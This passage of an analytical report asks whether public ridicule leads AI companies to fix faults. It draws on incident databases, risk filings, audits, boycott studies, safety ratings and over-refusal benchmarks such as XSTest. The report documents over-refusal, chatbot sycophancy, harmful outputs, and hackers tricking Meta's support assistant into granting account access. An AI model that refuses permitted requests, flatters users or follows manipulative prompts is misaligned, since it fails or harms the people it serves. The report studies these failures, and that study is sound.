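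Intervention by public authorities seems to help. In seven of the incidents with responses, a company harmed users with a system it had both built and deployed. Public authorities held the company to account in three of these, sometimes under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the responses were mostly limited to acknowledging the incident or temporarily disabling a feature. By contrast, when Microsoft's AI harmed another organisation, the company opened an official inquiry within a month. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a separate study of privacy and ethical incidents, also found few corrective measures.

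Repeated failures can change whom people blame. According to earlier research, people usually blame the human operator when an autonomous vehicle crashes. But after a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked police car, a journalist counted it as the third such crash with an emergency vehicle and asked why Tesla could sell an unfinished system. People did notice the repetition, which supports one step in the argument that mockery makes a second superficial fix more damaging to the company. The case doesn't show that Tesla made a deeper repair as a result.

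### What the press reports companies doing

Popchanovska and colleagues combined 9,705 entries from all three databases and had a language model, GPT-5-mini, extract every response that each article reported. The model found no responses in 2,803 entries, some of which did not describe an AI incident, and a formatting problem removed nine more. The model then sorted the remaining 6,893 entries into 32 types of response, with up to five types for each entry.

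The table gives the lowest and highest shares across the three databases. An entry can appear in several rows.

| Response reported | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Lawsuits, or action by police, courts or regulators | 33.5–44.6% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30.1–42.8% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of a system or feature | 19.5–25.2% |
| Compensation, or limits on selling the product | 12.6–15.8% |
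| Training and support for workers, users or victims | 10.8–16.5% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3.3–4.4% |

Google's pause on generating pictures of people and OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o would both count as restrictions or withdrawals. Many entries that report some response don't report a step like this, so the famous cases probably make it seem more common than it is for a company to visibly pull back after a failure. But the databases also include many scams and deepfakes by unknown people, where there may be no company with a product to withdraw. Restrictions and withdrawals would probably be more common after failures of popular chatbots.

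Legal and regulatory action appears more often than restrictions do. Journalists are especially likely to report lawsuits and fines, so the true share is probably lower. Even so, companies often face formal pressure alongside any ridicule.

Structural fixes are harder to find in these data. The type closest to retraining is "model alignment", and the closest to filtering is "content safety controls". Both are technical measures. Technical and governance measures make up 11 of the 32 types, but the published totals imply that together they received only about 15% of the labels in each database, where a label is one type assigned to one entry. In the AIAAIC Repository, five other types were more common than either retraining or filtering, and the rarest of the five appeared in 251 of 1,218 entries, so retraining and filtering can each appear in no more than about 21% of entries.

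Most retraining happens out of public view, so the data cannot show whether companies mostly make quick patches or make many structural fixes without disclosing them.

To check the model's labels, two people independently labeled 300 of the entries without seeing the model's choices. Popchanovska and colleagues measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of types that both chose by the number that at least one chose. If one person picks "investigation" and "restriction" and the other picks "investigation" and "denial", they share one type out of three, and the index is 0.33. Across the sample, the two people scored 0.66 with each other. The model scored 0.76 with one and 0.81 with the other.

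The model thus agreed with each person at least as much as the people agreed with each other. But everyone worked from the names of the types without their definitions. They also worked from responses the model had already extracted, so the check can't show whether the model missed anything in the original article.

Some types were also harder to recognise than others. The model and one of the people agreed about denial in 91% of the entries, but they would have agreed on about 83% by chance because most entries contained no denial. Cohen's kappa corrects for this using the formula (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>)/(1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>), where *P*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *P*<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for denial and 0.80 for restrictions on a system or feature. The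 low share for denial is therefore less reliable. It is also probably too low, because a company that stays silent seldom gives journalists anything to report.

### Announced fixes and completed fixes

An entry can show that a company promised a fix without showing that it made one. Popchanovska and colleagues labelled commitments the same way as completed actions, because news articles often don't distinguish between them.

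An incident record based only on early news can miss a company's later change of plan. After readers found errors in AI-written articles on the technology news site CNET, it corrected more than half of the articles, and its parent company paused such articles at several sites. In January 2023, CNET told staff that it would stop using AI to write articles, but in February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

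The labels also contain errors. GPT-5-mini marked neither CNET entry as a restriction, despite the pause. It did mark an entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer, but the restriction in that article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news summary tool.

Fixes are easier to trace when a regulator demands them, because a regulator can require a company to account for its internal changes and people who mock a chatbot can't. In 2023, after a data breach at OpenAI, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and gave it 20 days to report what it had done in response. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, fixed several of the violations and restored the service while the investigation continued.

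Timing can also make a fix look like a response to the wrong event. One entry concerned researchers who posed as vulnerable teenagers and got dangerous advice from ChatGPT. The article in that entry also reported that OpenAI would add reminders to take breaks and change how the chatbot handled personal problems. It described these changes as a response to wider criticism of how ChatGPT treated distressed users, so the researchers' test may have played no part in them.

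### From headlines to risk reports

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about important risks to their business, and they can face legal liability for misleading statements. Their filings show whether a company includes a public failure in its formal account of its risks.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 9,001 incidents from the same three databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies. They used language models to sort the incidents and passages from the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident, so they could check whether the company disclosed that type of risk each time.

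Half of the 1,901 incidents involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither before nor after the incident. In another 44.5%, the company disclosed it both before and after. Only 5.2% involved a risk that the company first disclosed after the incident. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of incidents in which a system failed, made errors or came under attack, but for only 2% of incidents involving wider social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

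Companies also rarely discussed the incident itself in their disclosures. In April 2026, hackers began tricking Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to other people's Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned investors about security weaknesses in its AI, and it revised that warning in its next filing without adding anything about this type of risk. Of the 1,901 incidents, companies reported 33 themselves, and another 23 led to a revision that mentioned the technology, product or harm involved.

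Companies' own failures did not seem to determine when they began disclosing a risk. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 times that a company began disclosing a new type of AI risk, and only 6% came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Of all 972, 94% came in 2023 or later, after ChatGPT's release had drawn attention to AI in general.

Public embarrassment does appear in these documents, but mainly as a general threat to the company. In August 2018, two years after Tay, Microsoft warned investors that controversial AI products might cause "brand or reputational harm". The warning supports the idea that companies see reputational damage as a business risk, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft had learned a particular lesson from Tay.

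A missing disclosure also doesn't mean that a company failed to repair its product. Filings are written for investors, and a failure that is serious for the people affected may be financially trivial for a company as large as Alphabet, Google's parent. Some companies made substantial changes that had little to do with their filings. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press.

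The study excludes private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and X. OpenAI had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. The results are therefore least informative about several of the companies people mock most.

### How press coverage distorts the comparison

All three studies depend on what journalists choose to cover. Surprising or controversial failures are more likely to become news, and the AI Incident Database takes its reports almost entirely from English-language media. Nobody can use these records to estimate how often AI fails or how often companies fix failures that never became public.

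Press coverage can even make ridicule appear to reduce fixes. In an invented example, people mock 1,000 faults but not another 1,000, and companies publicly fix 20% of each group, so ridicule makes no difference. Journalists report 90% of the mocked faults, whether or not companies fix them. They report half of the unmocked faults that companies fix, because a recall or withdrawal is news, but only 10% of those left unfixed. Among the reported faults, companies would then have fixed 20% of the mocked ones and about 56% of the unmocked ones.

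The database would then contain 900 mocked faults, of which companies had fixed 180 (20%), and 180 unmocked faults, of which they had fixed 100 (56%). A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that ridicule discourages fixes. Different reporting habits could lead the researcher to wrongly conclude that ridicule encourages them.

The number of articles attached to an incident does not measure how much ridicule it drew. A single enthusiastic contributor often submits many of the articles about an incident, and one such contributor told Richards and colleagues about stopping a search when new articles added nothing interesting or when time ran out. A long list may also consist entirely of sober reporting about a lawsuit.

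*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to look for the root causes of significant incidents. The agency's findings could show whether a company had fixed the cause or only the visible fault. Researchers would still need separate evidence of how much people had mocked the company.

### How researchers could measure ridicule

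Researchers could add evidence of public ridicule to the existing databases. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* already includes one scheme for classifying harms and another for the technical and process factors behind an incident, but neither is designed to record ridicule.

A suitable study would start with a random sample of incidents in which a known company had a product it could change. It would also need cases of over-refusal from user forums and news reports, because the databases contain so few. For each case, researchers would collect only posts and articles from before the company's first change, because people also mock the fixes, as they did with Grok's paywall.

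Coders would mark each post for ridicule, reasoned criticism, legal threats and customers saying they will leave, with more than one mark allowed per post. The study would need both the number and the share of posts that mock the company. A minor fault might attract 50 posts, 45 of them jokes, while a scandal might attract a million posts, 100,000 of them jokes. The scandal probably puts more pressure on the company, even though a smaller share of its posts are jokes.

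Other coders, who had not seen the ridicule scores, would classify what the company did. After six months, they would check which promises the company had kept. The table shows how they might code GPT-4o's flattery.

| What to record | Possible values | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Bad output or overly strict safeguard | Bad output |
| Ridicule before the first change | Number and share of posts | Widespread, but nobody has counted it |
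| Other pressure before the first change | Experts, customers, regulators, internal data | Testers' doubts and usage data |
| First change | Patch, structural fix, rollback, denial or none | Patch to the system prompt |
| Position after six months | Promised, in use or confirmed by outsiders | New model in use, but release rules hard to verify |
| Recurrence | Same fault, milder fault or none found | Milder flattery |

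Researchers could then compare incidents that were similarly harmful and brought similar legal pressure but attracted different amounts of ridicule. If companies made structural fixes after 20% of lightly mocked incidents and 30% of heavily mocked ones, a study would need about 290 incidents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The 48 incidents with tagged responses would be far too few.

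## Studies that compare companies under pressure with others

A company that fixes its product after public ridicule might have made the same fix anyway. Engineers find faults on their own, and new versions of software usually make fewer mistakes than old ones. Researchers can account for this by comparing the company with similar ones that were not criticised. If its error rate falls from 30% to 10% after public criticism, while the rates at similar companies fall from 30% to 15%, researchers would attribute only 5 of the 20 percentage points to the criticism. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that both groups would have improved equally if neither had been criticised.

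The studies closest to this design concern public pressure that is not mainly ridicule: an audit that named companies, the publication of security flaws, consumer boycotts and safety ratings. Like ridicule, each of these publicly links a named company to a fault.

### Naming companies for errors on faces

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial software that guessed whether a face was male or female. They named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++, and showed that all three companies' products made many mistakes on darker-skinned women. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the three products in August 2018 on the same photographs of members of parliament, and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

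| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions within seven months. Their average error rate for darker-skinned women was then about 7.5%, against 27% for the two companies the audit had not named. Individual rates varied a lot, and IBM's was closer to that of Kairos, one of the two unnamed companies, than to Microsoft's.

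Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, the unnamed companies, so they couldn't measure how much either had improved over the same period. But Amazon is unlikely to have improved as much as the three named companies. To match even IBM's improvement of 17.7 percentage points, the smallest of the three, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49%, close to random guessing. Kairos would have had to start at about 40%, which is more plausible but still very high for a product on sale.

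The study covers only five companies, and the ones it named were not chosen at random. The named companies may have had better engineers or already been preparing new versions. A stronger design would test every company at the start and randomly choose whose results to publish first, but customers of the other companies would not learn of known errors until later.

*Saving Face* (2020), a follow-up audit, used a different set of photographs and covered more tasks than guessing a person's sex. It reports that the companies auditors had already named still had smaller gaps between groups on the new photographs, so they had not simply tuned their software to the old ones. Amazon had also updated its product by then, after Raji and Buolamwini published its results. But Amazon and Microsoft both had their smallest gaps in the one task for which auditors had publicly criticised them. The improvement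 seems to have been real but narrow, and companies may fix only the problems that auditors name.

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police without a federal law. These were much bigger changes than the new versions released in 2018. The audits had helped to make the case against the technology, but the timing suggests that the protests prompted these changes. In *Actionable Auditing Revisited*, an update of their paper, Raji and Buolamwini (2023) write that they still struggle to understand the real-world effect of such audits.

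*Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) more confidently credits outside scrutiny of the face-analysis products with making AI fairer. It also gives the example of Twitter, which stopped automatically cropping most image previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that the cropping tool favoured white faces. But a list of successes can't show how often scrutiny works. Most audits take place inside companies, so the public may never hear of faults that companies fixed without public embarrassment.

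The face-analysis audit was more like a bug report than a joke, because it gave engineers separate error rates for each group and a test they could repeat. A screenshot of ChatGPT praising a terrible business idea offers neither, though it also shows the public a fault that is easy to understand. The study therefore makes it more plausible that public embarrassment speeds up repairs, but mockery without measurements might lead to worse repairs.

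### Publishing security flaws

Someone who finds a security flaw in software can report it privately or publish it, but publishing it also informs attackers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examines how publication affects the time companies take to release a patch. It combines records from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, and SecurityFocus, a website that published them.

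Comparing average waiting times would be misleading, because some flaws still have no patch when a study ends. Researchers usually estimate a hazard rate instead, which is the chance that a company releases a patch at a given moment if it hasn't already. In a common form of the model, a secret flaw has the hazard rate *h*<sub>0</sub>(*t*) at time *t*, and publication multiplies it by a constant, *e*<sup>β</sup>. Arora and colleagues estimate that publication multiplied the rate by nearly two and a half. An earlier version of their paper, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), put the increase at 137%, a factor of 2.37, and found that immediate publication brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

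The factor describes how quickly companies release patches, not how many flaws they eventually fix. If a company had a 2% chance each day of patching a secret flaw and a 5% chance of patching a public one, it would patch about 45% of the secret flaws and 79% of the public ones within 30 days. After 200 days, it would have patched 98% of the secret flaws and almost all of the public ones.

People don't decide at random which flaws to publish. Companies patched severe flaws faster, so if people are more willing to publish severe flaws, some of the apparent effect of publication could come from severity. A statistical model can adjust for severity only as well as the data measure it. Companies also responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. The 2006 version suggests that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with companies and that its analysis was useful to them. If so, private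 expert help can also speed up repairs, and a study that measured only publicity would miss that effect.

Arora and colleagues measured how quickly patches were released, but not their quality. Some patches are incomplete. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown security flaws, reviewed 24 flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 before a patch existed. Six were closely related to publicly known flaws, and in some cases an attacker needed to change only a line or two of older attack code. More thorough repairs might have prevented those attacks. But Project Zero did not compare patches made under public pressure with others, so haste is only one possible reason for the poor repairs.

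Once a security flaw is published, attackers know the details, and the company has to protect its customers before somebody harms them. The closest equivalent in AI is a published jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, because anyone can copy it. Most ridicule, such as the jokes about Gemini's Vikings, creates no such deadline, so the factor of nearly two and a half is probably too high for ordinary ridicule. It also doesn't apply to safeguards that people mock as too strict, since a security patch is supposed to add protection.

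### What boycotts win

Boycotts are more like ridicule, because they work mainly by damaging a company's image. In the 2017 Northwestern IPR article *Do Boycotts Work?*, the management scholar Brayden King explains that a typical boycott has little effect on sales, because shoppers are slow to change their habits and the people who join often weren't customers anyway. He says the best predictor of a boycott's success is how much media attention it gets, rather than how many people sign a petition.

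King (2008) studied boycotts that major US newspapers reported between 1990 and 2005, and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received heavy coverage. Coverage had a stronger effect if the company's reputation had already declined. The Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011) describes a related study by King of 133 boycotts of 177 companies. About a quarter of the boycotts won a concession. A target's share price fell by an average of 0.5% after the announcement and by 0.7% for each day of national coverage.

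A quarter is probably too high for boycotts in general, because the sample leaves out those that no national newspaper covered. King's 2008 study also compares boycotted companies with one another, so coverage and concessions could rise together even if coverage had no effect. For example, journalists may pay more attention to a serious complaint, and a company may be more willing to concede to one. King (2011) found that continuing media attention worsened the disruption to a company's market, so the effect of embarrassment is also hard to separate from that of financial damage.

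Large, formal organisations are much better than others at getting coverage for a boycott, according to the Kellogg School. But a funny failure can reach the newspapers without such an organisation behind it. If coverage is what moves companies, ridicule could be quite effective while the story lasts, which may not be long. By 2017, King was suggesting that companies might do better to wait, because so many boycotts were competing for attention that the public could not follow any of them for long.

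King's finding about reputation is harder to reconcile with Grok. The chatbot had praised Hitler only six months before the scandal over sexualised images, which should have made xAI quicker to give way, but the company first responded by introducing a paywall. One company can't refute a statistical tendency, but this case is a reason to be cautious about applying results from consumer brands to a company whose owner enjoys a public fight.

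These studies also don't distinguish between quick patches and structural fixes. They count it as a concession when a company meets some of the boycotters' demands, whether by lastingly changing how it makes its products or by withdrawing one advertisement.

### Publicity about good works

Companies can respond to a boycott without addressing the complaint. In *Keeping up Appearances*, McDonnell and King (2013) counted the press releases in which companies advertised good works such as disaster relief, support for schools and environmental programmes. They matched the company in each of 221 boycott cases with one that was not facing a boycott but was similar in size, reputation and number of earlier good-works releases.

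| Average number of good-works press releases | Six months before the boycott | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | 2.41 |

The boycotted companies issued 0.95 more good-works releases on average, while the matched companies issued 0.20 fewer, so the difference-in-differences is 1.15. McDonnell and King also fitted a model that adjusted for each company's other press releases and stable differences between companies. Its coefficient of 0.455 means that boycotts raised the rate of good-works releases by about 58% (*e*<sup>0.455</sup> ≈ 1.58).

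After a boycott began, none of the companies' good-works releases mentioned it. McDonnell and King argue that companies were trying to dilute the bad news, because answering the critics would have drawn more attention to them. The rate of good-works releases rose by 12% for each additional newspaper article about the boycott. The companies did not become detectably more generous, as the later releases were no more likely than earlier ones to announce a donation, and the donations were no larger.

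Of all the evidence from outside AI, this study has the best comparison group, and its result is discouraging. It suggests that a company may respond to ridicule by changing the subject, as well as by patching the product, fixing the cause or removing the safeguard. A researcher who counted an AI company's safety announcements after an outcry could easily mistake publicity for repair. But the study did not measure whether the companies also dealt with the complaint, so they may have done both.

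Such gestures sometimes make companies more open to later demands. Kellogg Insight's *How do activists create change* discusses research by King and colleagues on 300 large US companies between 1993 and 2009. Some had set up a board committee on social responsibility or begun publishing reports on it, often after activists had targeted them. These companies later became more receptive to shareholders' proposals on social issues than matched companies that had done neither. An AI company that publishes a postmortem mainly to calm its critics might likewise find it harder to ignore them next time.

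McDonnell and King did not match companies within the same industry in their main analysis, partly because one company's crisis often spreads to its competitors. They checked 50 cases against companies in the same industry and got similar results. This spread would be a bigger problem for studies of AI, because there are so few leading developers and they watch each other closely. When people laughed at GPT-4o's flattery, every other developer could test its own model for the same fault. If they did, a comparison between OpenAI and its rivals would understate the effect of the mockery.

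### Public ratings of AI developers

Repeating the face-analysis study with today's chatbots would also be difficult because a provider can change a model without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared how GPT-4.1 treated company founders with different names and backgrounds in two rounds about a year apart. The first round's data did not record exactly which model produced the answers, so the researchers had to rely on their own code to establish that it was GPT-4.1. They repeated part of the test five weeks after the second round, which let them compare the change over a year with the change over five weeks. An audit comparing chatbots that had been mocked with others that had not would need similar repeats to distinguish a fix from ordinary variation.

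Public ratings follow AI companies over several years but have no comparison group of unrated companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about how they build their models and what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025.

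The rise in 2024 is fairly good evidence that ratings can change what companies do, even without a comparison group. The researchers asked companies to submit reports for the index, and the companies disclosed information they had never made public on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. Every company the index had scored the year before revealed something new. These reports would not have existed without the index. But the researchers also spent months discussing the scores with company employees, so patient requests may have influenced the companies more than the embarrassment of a low score did.

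The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan and colleagues had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. The new companies can't explain the whole fall, because six companies scored in both years lost an average of 15.5 points, from 2 at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Harder indicators could explain much of the rest. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

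A change in a company's score may also not be a reaction to the ratings. AI21 Labs rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025, while Meta went from first to last among the six companies scored in all three editions. Unusually low scores tend to rise the next time and unusually high ones tend to fall, even if nobody reacts to the ratings. A study of mocked companies would have the same problem, because people tend to mock a company when its product is at its worst.

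Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the 2025 ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, public embarrassment may push the worst companies towards the industry's normal standard without raising that standard. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Under Baron's theory of private politics, such companies are less vulnerable to public pressure, so we would not expect them to score highest. They may do so because their customers ask for more information before buying.

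The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, grades companies on safety. When it published the first edition of its grades in 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Journalists still shamed the companies, including Kulp (2025), who joked in *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* that a later edition was not a report card that tech companies would want on the fridge.

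In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded eight companies that had also appeared in the previous edition, in December 2025. OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades than before, three companies kept theirs, and only Meta improved. Meta and xAI had both received a D in December, but Meta rose to a D+ and xAI failed, so the same public grade was followed by opposite results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, which had failed in 2024, all had higher grades than in the first edition.

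A company's grade can fall without the company becoming less careful. Seven experts set the grades using their own judgement, and the 2026 edition added questions about military work and about how companies respond to serious incidents. Meta's improvement also has other possible causes. It had published a more detailed safety framework, but so had several competitors, as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

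Ratings may also encourage companies to publish more without changing what they do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviews several rating schemes and finds that they all lack information about practices inside companies. Answering a questionnaire is one of the easier ways for a company to look better. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) describes five companies answering the institute's survey for the first time as a win for transparency.

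The same companies have meanwhile retreated from some of their most demanding promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged to pause development on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that all four have weakened or dropped those pledges. They did this while the institute was grading them, and its reviewers criticised them for it. They might have retreated further without the ratings, but the prospect of a bad grade did not stop them. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The best grade in the industry was only a C+, so none of them had a competitor with a much better grade.

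## Tests of refusal on models and users

Over-refusal is one of the few mocked faults that researchers have counted in much the same way for several years. They began counting it after people joked about Llama 2, a family of models Meta released in July 2023. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that within days of the release, users found that the chat version would not explain how to make spicy mayonnaise or how to kill a process (stop a running program).

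Meta already knew that the model refused too much. Lambert noted that Meta's paper reported a refusal rate of up to 27% for borderline requests, and inferred that the company was working on the problem. Meta had also reported a false refusal rate of about 0.05%, which *Llama We Doing This Again*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dismissed as absurd. The lower figure came from a dataset for measuring helpfulness, in which few requests presumably looked dangerous. To measure how often a model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones, researchers needed harmless questions that look dangerous.

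### From a joke to a benchmark

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that models might mistake for harmful ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, as in "kill a Python process". Others ask about violence in video games, historical events, the meaning of a word or the private details of fictional characters. The paper also includes 200 harmful counterparts, such as "kill a person", made by changing as few words as possible. A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the harmless questions, but the harmful ones would reveal the problem.

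Three of the researchers read the answers and sorted them into full answers, full refusals and partial refusals. In a partial refusal, the model declines and helps in the same reply, for example by objecting to killing time at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass the time.

| Model | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmless questions partly refused | Harmful questions fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|
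| Llama 2, original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, guardrail system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |

Llama 2 wouldn't discuss killing someone in the game *Call of Duty*, and it treated a question about the location of the British prime minister's office as a threat to privacy. Most of the questions GPT-4 refused were about fictional people, such as one about James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues think the models had learned to react to particular words instead of the whole question.

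The table also shows the effects of two quick patches. Meta stopped using Llama 2's original system prompt by default. In a notice reproduced on the Chinese AI platform OpenI, Meta attributed the change to community feedback and its own analysis, and said overly broad instructions to be cautious can cause false refusals. Röttger and colleagues, who had already published early results, write that Meta acted in response to "this, and other criticism".

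Removing the prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions by more than half, and Llama 2 still didn't fully answer any of the harmful ones. On this test, Meta gave up little safety by withdrawing the prompt. But Llama 2 still refused some harmless questions because of its training. It would now explain how to build a weapon in *Minecraft* but still refused to help somebody beat their partner at checkers. Meta also advised developers to keep using separate safety classifiers.

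Shortly after Röttger and colleagues told Mistral that its model was answering harmful questions, the company added a note saying that the model was intentionally unmoderated, and offered a guardrail system prompt as an alternative. The prompt made the model stricter. It fully answered 7 of 200 harmful questions, down from 128, and fully refused 24 of 250 harmless ones, up from 2.

That seems a good trade-off on these questions, although harmless requests greatly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. The protection was uneven, since the model refused to justify discrimination against Romani people but would justify it against disabled people. Mistral made the change after researchers contacted it directly, so a company may add a quick patch like this without being publicly embarrassed.

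### Refusal rates since 2023

Developers soon began publishing their own results on XSTest. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3*, from March 2024, reports that wrong refusals fell from 35.1% for Claude 2.1 to 9% for Claude 3 Opus.

Comparing figures from different companies is riskier, because the refusal rate depends on the counting method. Röttger and colleagues also tried software that looks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" at the start of a reply. The software counted GPT-4 as refusing 13.2% of the harmless questions, partly because it counted a sympathetic reply about a dead hamster as a refusal.

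More recent XSTest figures are lower, but their origin is unclear. Wizwand's *Over-refusal Evaluation on XSTest (test)*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5.2% for GPT-5. It dates both results to February 2025, six months before OpenAI released GPT-5, so at least the date is wrong.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it extended XSTest's approach to new prompts, 340 harmless and 240 harmful. Llama 2 with its original system prompt had refused about 60% of XSTest's harmless questions fully or partly. On the newer test, Llama 3.3, a later Meta model, refused 5.4% of the harmless prompts fully or partly, and DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9%. The two tests aren't identical, but the gap between the Llama models is very large. Because the prompts were new, Meta could not have achieved Llama 3.3's low rate just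 by patching the questions that people had joked about.

Other models still refused often. DeepSeek-Coder, which specialises in programming, refused 21% of the harmless prompts, and Qwen2-VL, which also handles images, refused about 27%. (The paper gives 57.2% for Qwen2-VL in one place, but its breakdown by type of prompt fits the lower figure.)

The same researchers found far more refusals in longer conversations. They wrote 30 scenarios, such as an ethics class or a magical world, each with 20 requests that are harmless in that setting. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered just over 60% of the requests on average, and Qwen2-VL refused about 70%.

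This part of the study probably overstates the problem. The researchers gave each model the scenario only with the first request. After that, the model saw only the new request and up to four of its most recent replies. By the twentieth request, it might have had little sign that the conversation was still set in a magical world, which would make refusing a request about assassination more reasonable than the score implies.

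A low refusal rate for a model also doesn't guarantee that its users will see few refusals. Anyone who tested Fable 5 without its classifiers would have missed most of the blocks that people complained about.

### Whether harmful answers increased

A developer could reduce over-refusal by making its model refuse fewer prompts of every kind, harmful ones included. Among the four models that Yuan, Nie and colleagues tested, those that refused few harmless prompts also tended to refuse fewer harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1 refused 81.3% of the harmful prompts and Llama 3.3 refused 83.75%, compared with about 91% for Qwen2-VL.

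Llama 2 had not fully answered any of XSTest's harmful questions, so Meta may have given up some protection along with the silly refusals. But the newer test includes harmful requests presented as role-play, which get past safeguards more easily, and the study did not test Llama 2 on them.

Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has fewer wrong refusals and more correct ones than Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of requests that broke the company's rules, up from 97.27% for Claude Opus 4. A company can therefore make a model better at telling requests it should refuse from those it should answer, as well as making it refuse more or less often.

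Anthropic found that Fable 5 very rarely refused harmless requests but gave some worse responses to users discussing suicide and self-harm. It says it largely fixed these problems by updating the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai. This quick patch presumably did nothing for people who used the model through another company's software.

OpenAI had a similar result in March 2026 with GPT-5.3 Instant, an update to ChatGPT's most-used model. The company said the update significantly reduced unnecessary refusals. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, on tests of forbidden sexual content and self-harm, and slightly worse on a test of health advice.

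OpenAI chose difficult cases for the content tests, so the scores don't measure how often ordinary users got harmful answers. When it tried the model with real users before launch, it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. For sexual content, it relied on other safeguards within ChatGPT. The lower scores could be a result of making the model less cautious, but OpenAI doesn't say that they are.

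OpenAI's announcement illustrated the drop in refusals with an example, but the company published the worse safety scores. Publishing those scores is also evidence against the prediction that ridiculed companies would report a drop in refusals but not a rise in harmful answers.

### The reasons developers give

Three developers have publicly linked changes in refusal to complaints. Meta cited feedback from its community when it dropped Llama 2's system prompt. Anthropic used feedback from customers and users to collect harmless requests that Claude 2.1 had refused, then tested the Claude 3 models on them. OpenAI wrote in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that it had heard that the previous model refused questions it could safely answer, or answered in ways that felt "overly cautious or preachy".

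None of the companies mentions being mocked. The "feedback" they cite could include a viral joke, a thumbs-down rating or an email from a large customer. OpenAI came closest when it conceded that GPT-5.2 Instant's tone could feel "cringe", a word its users had also been using. But it also had commercial reasons to listen. Data Phoenix's *GPT-5.3 Instant will hopefully stop telling users they are not broken* says the tone had reportedly led people to cancel their subscriptions.

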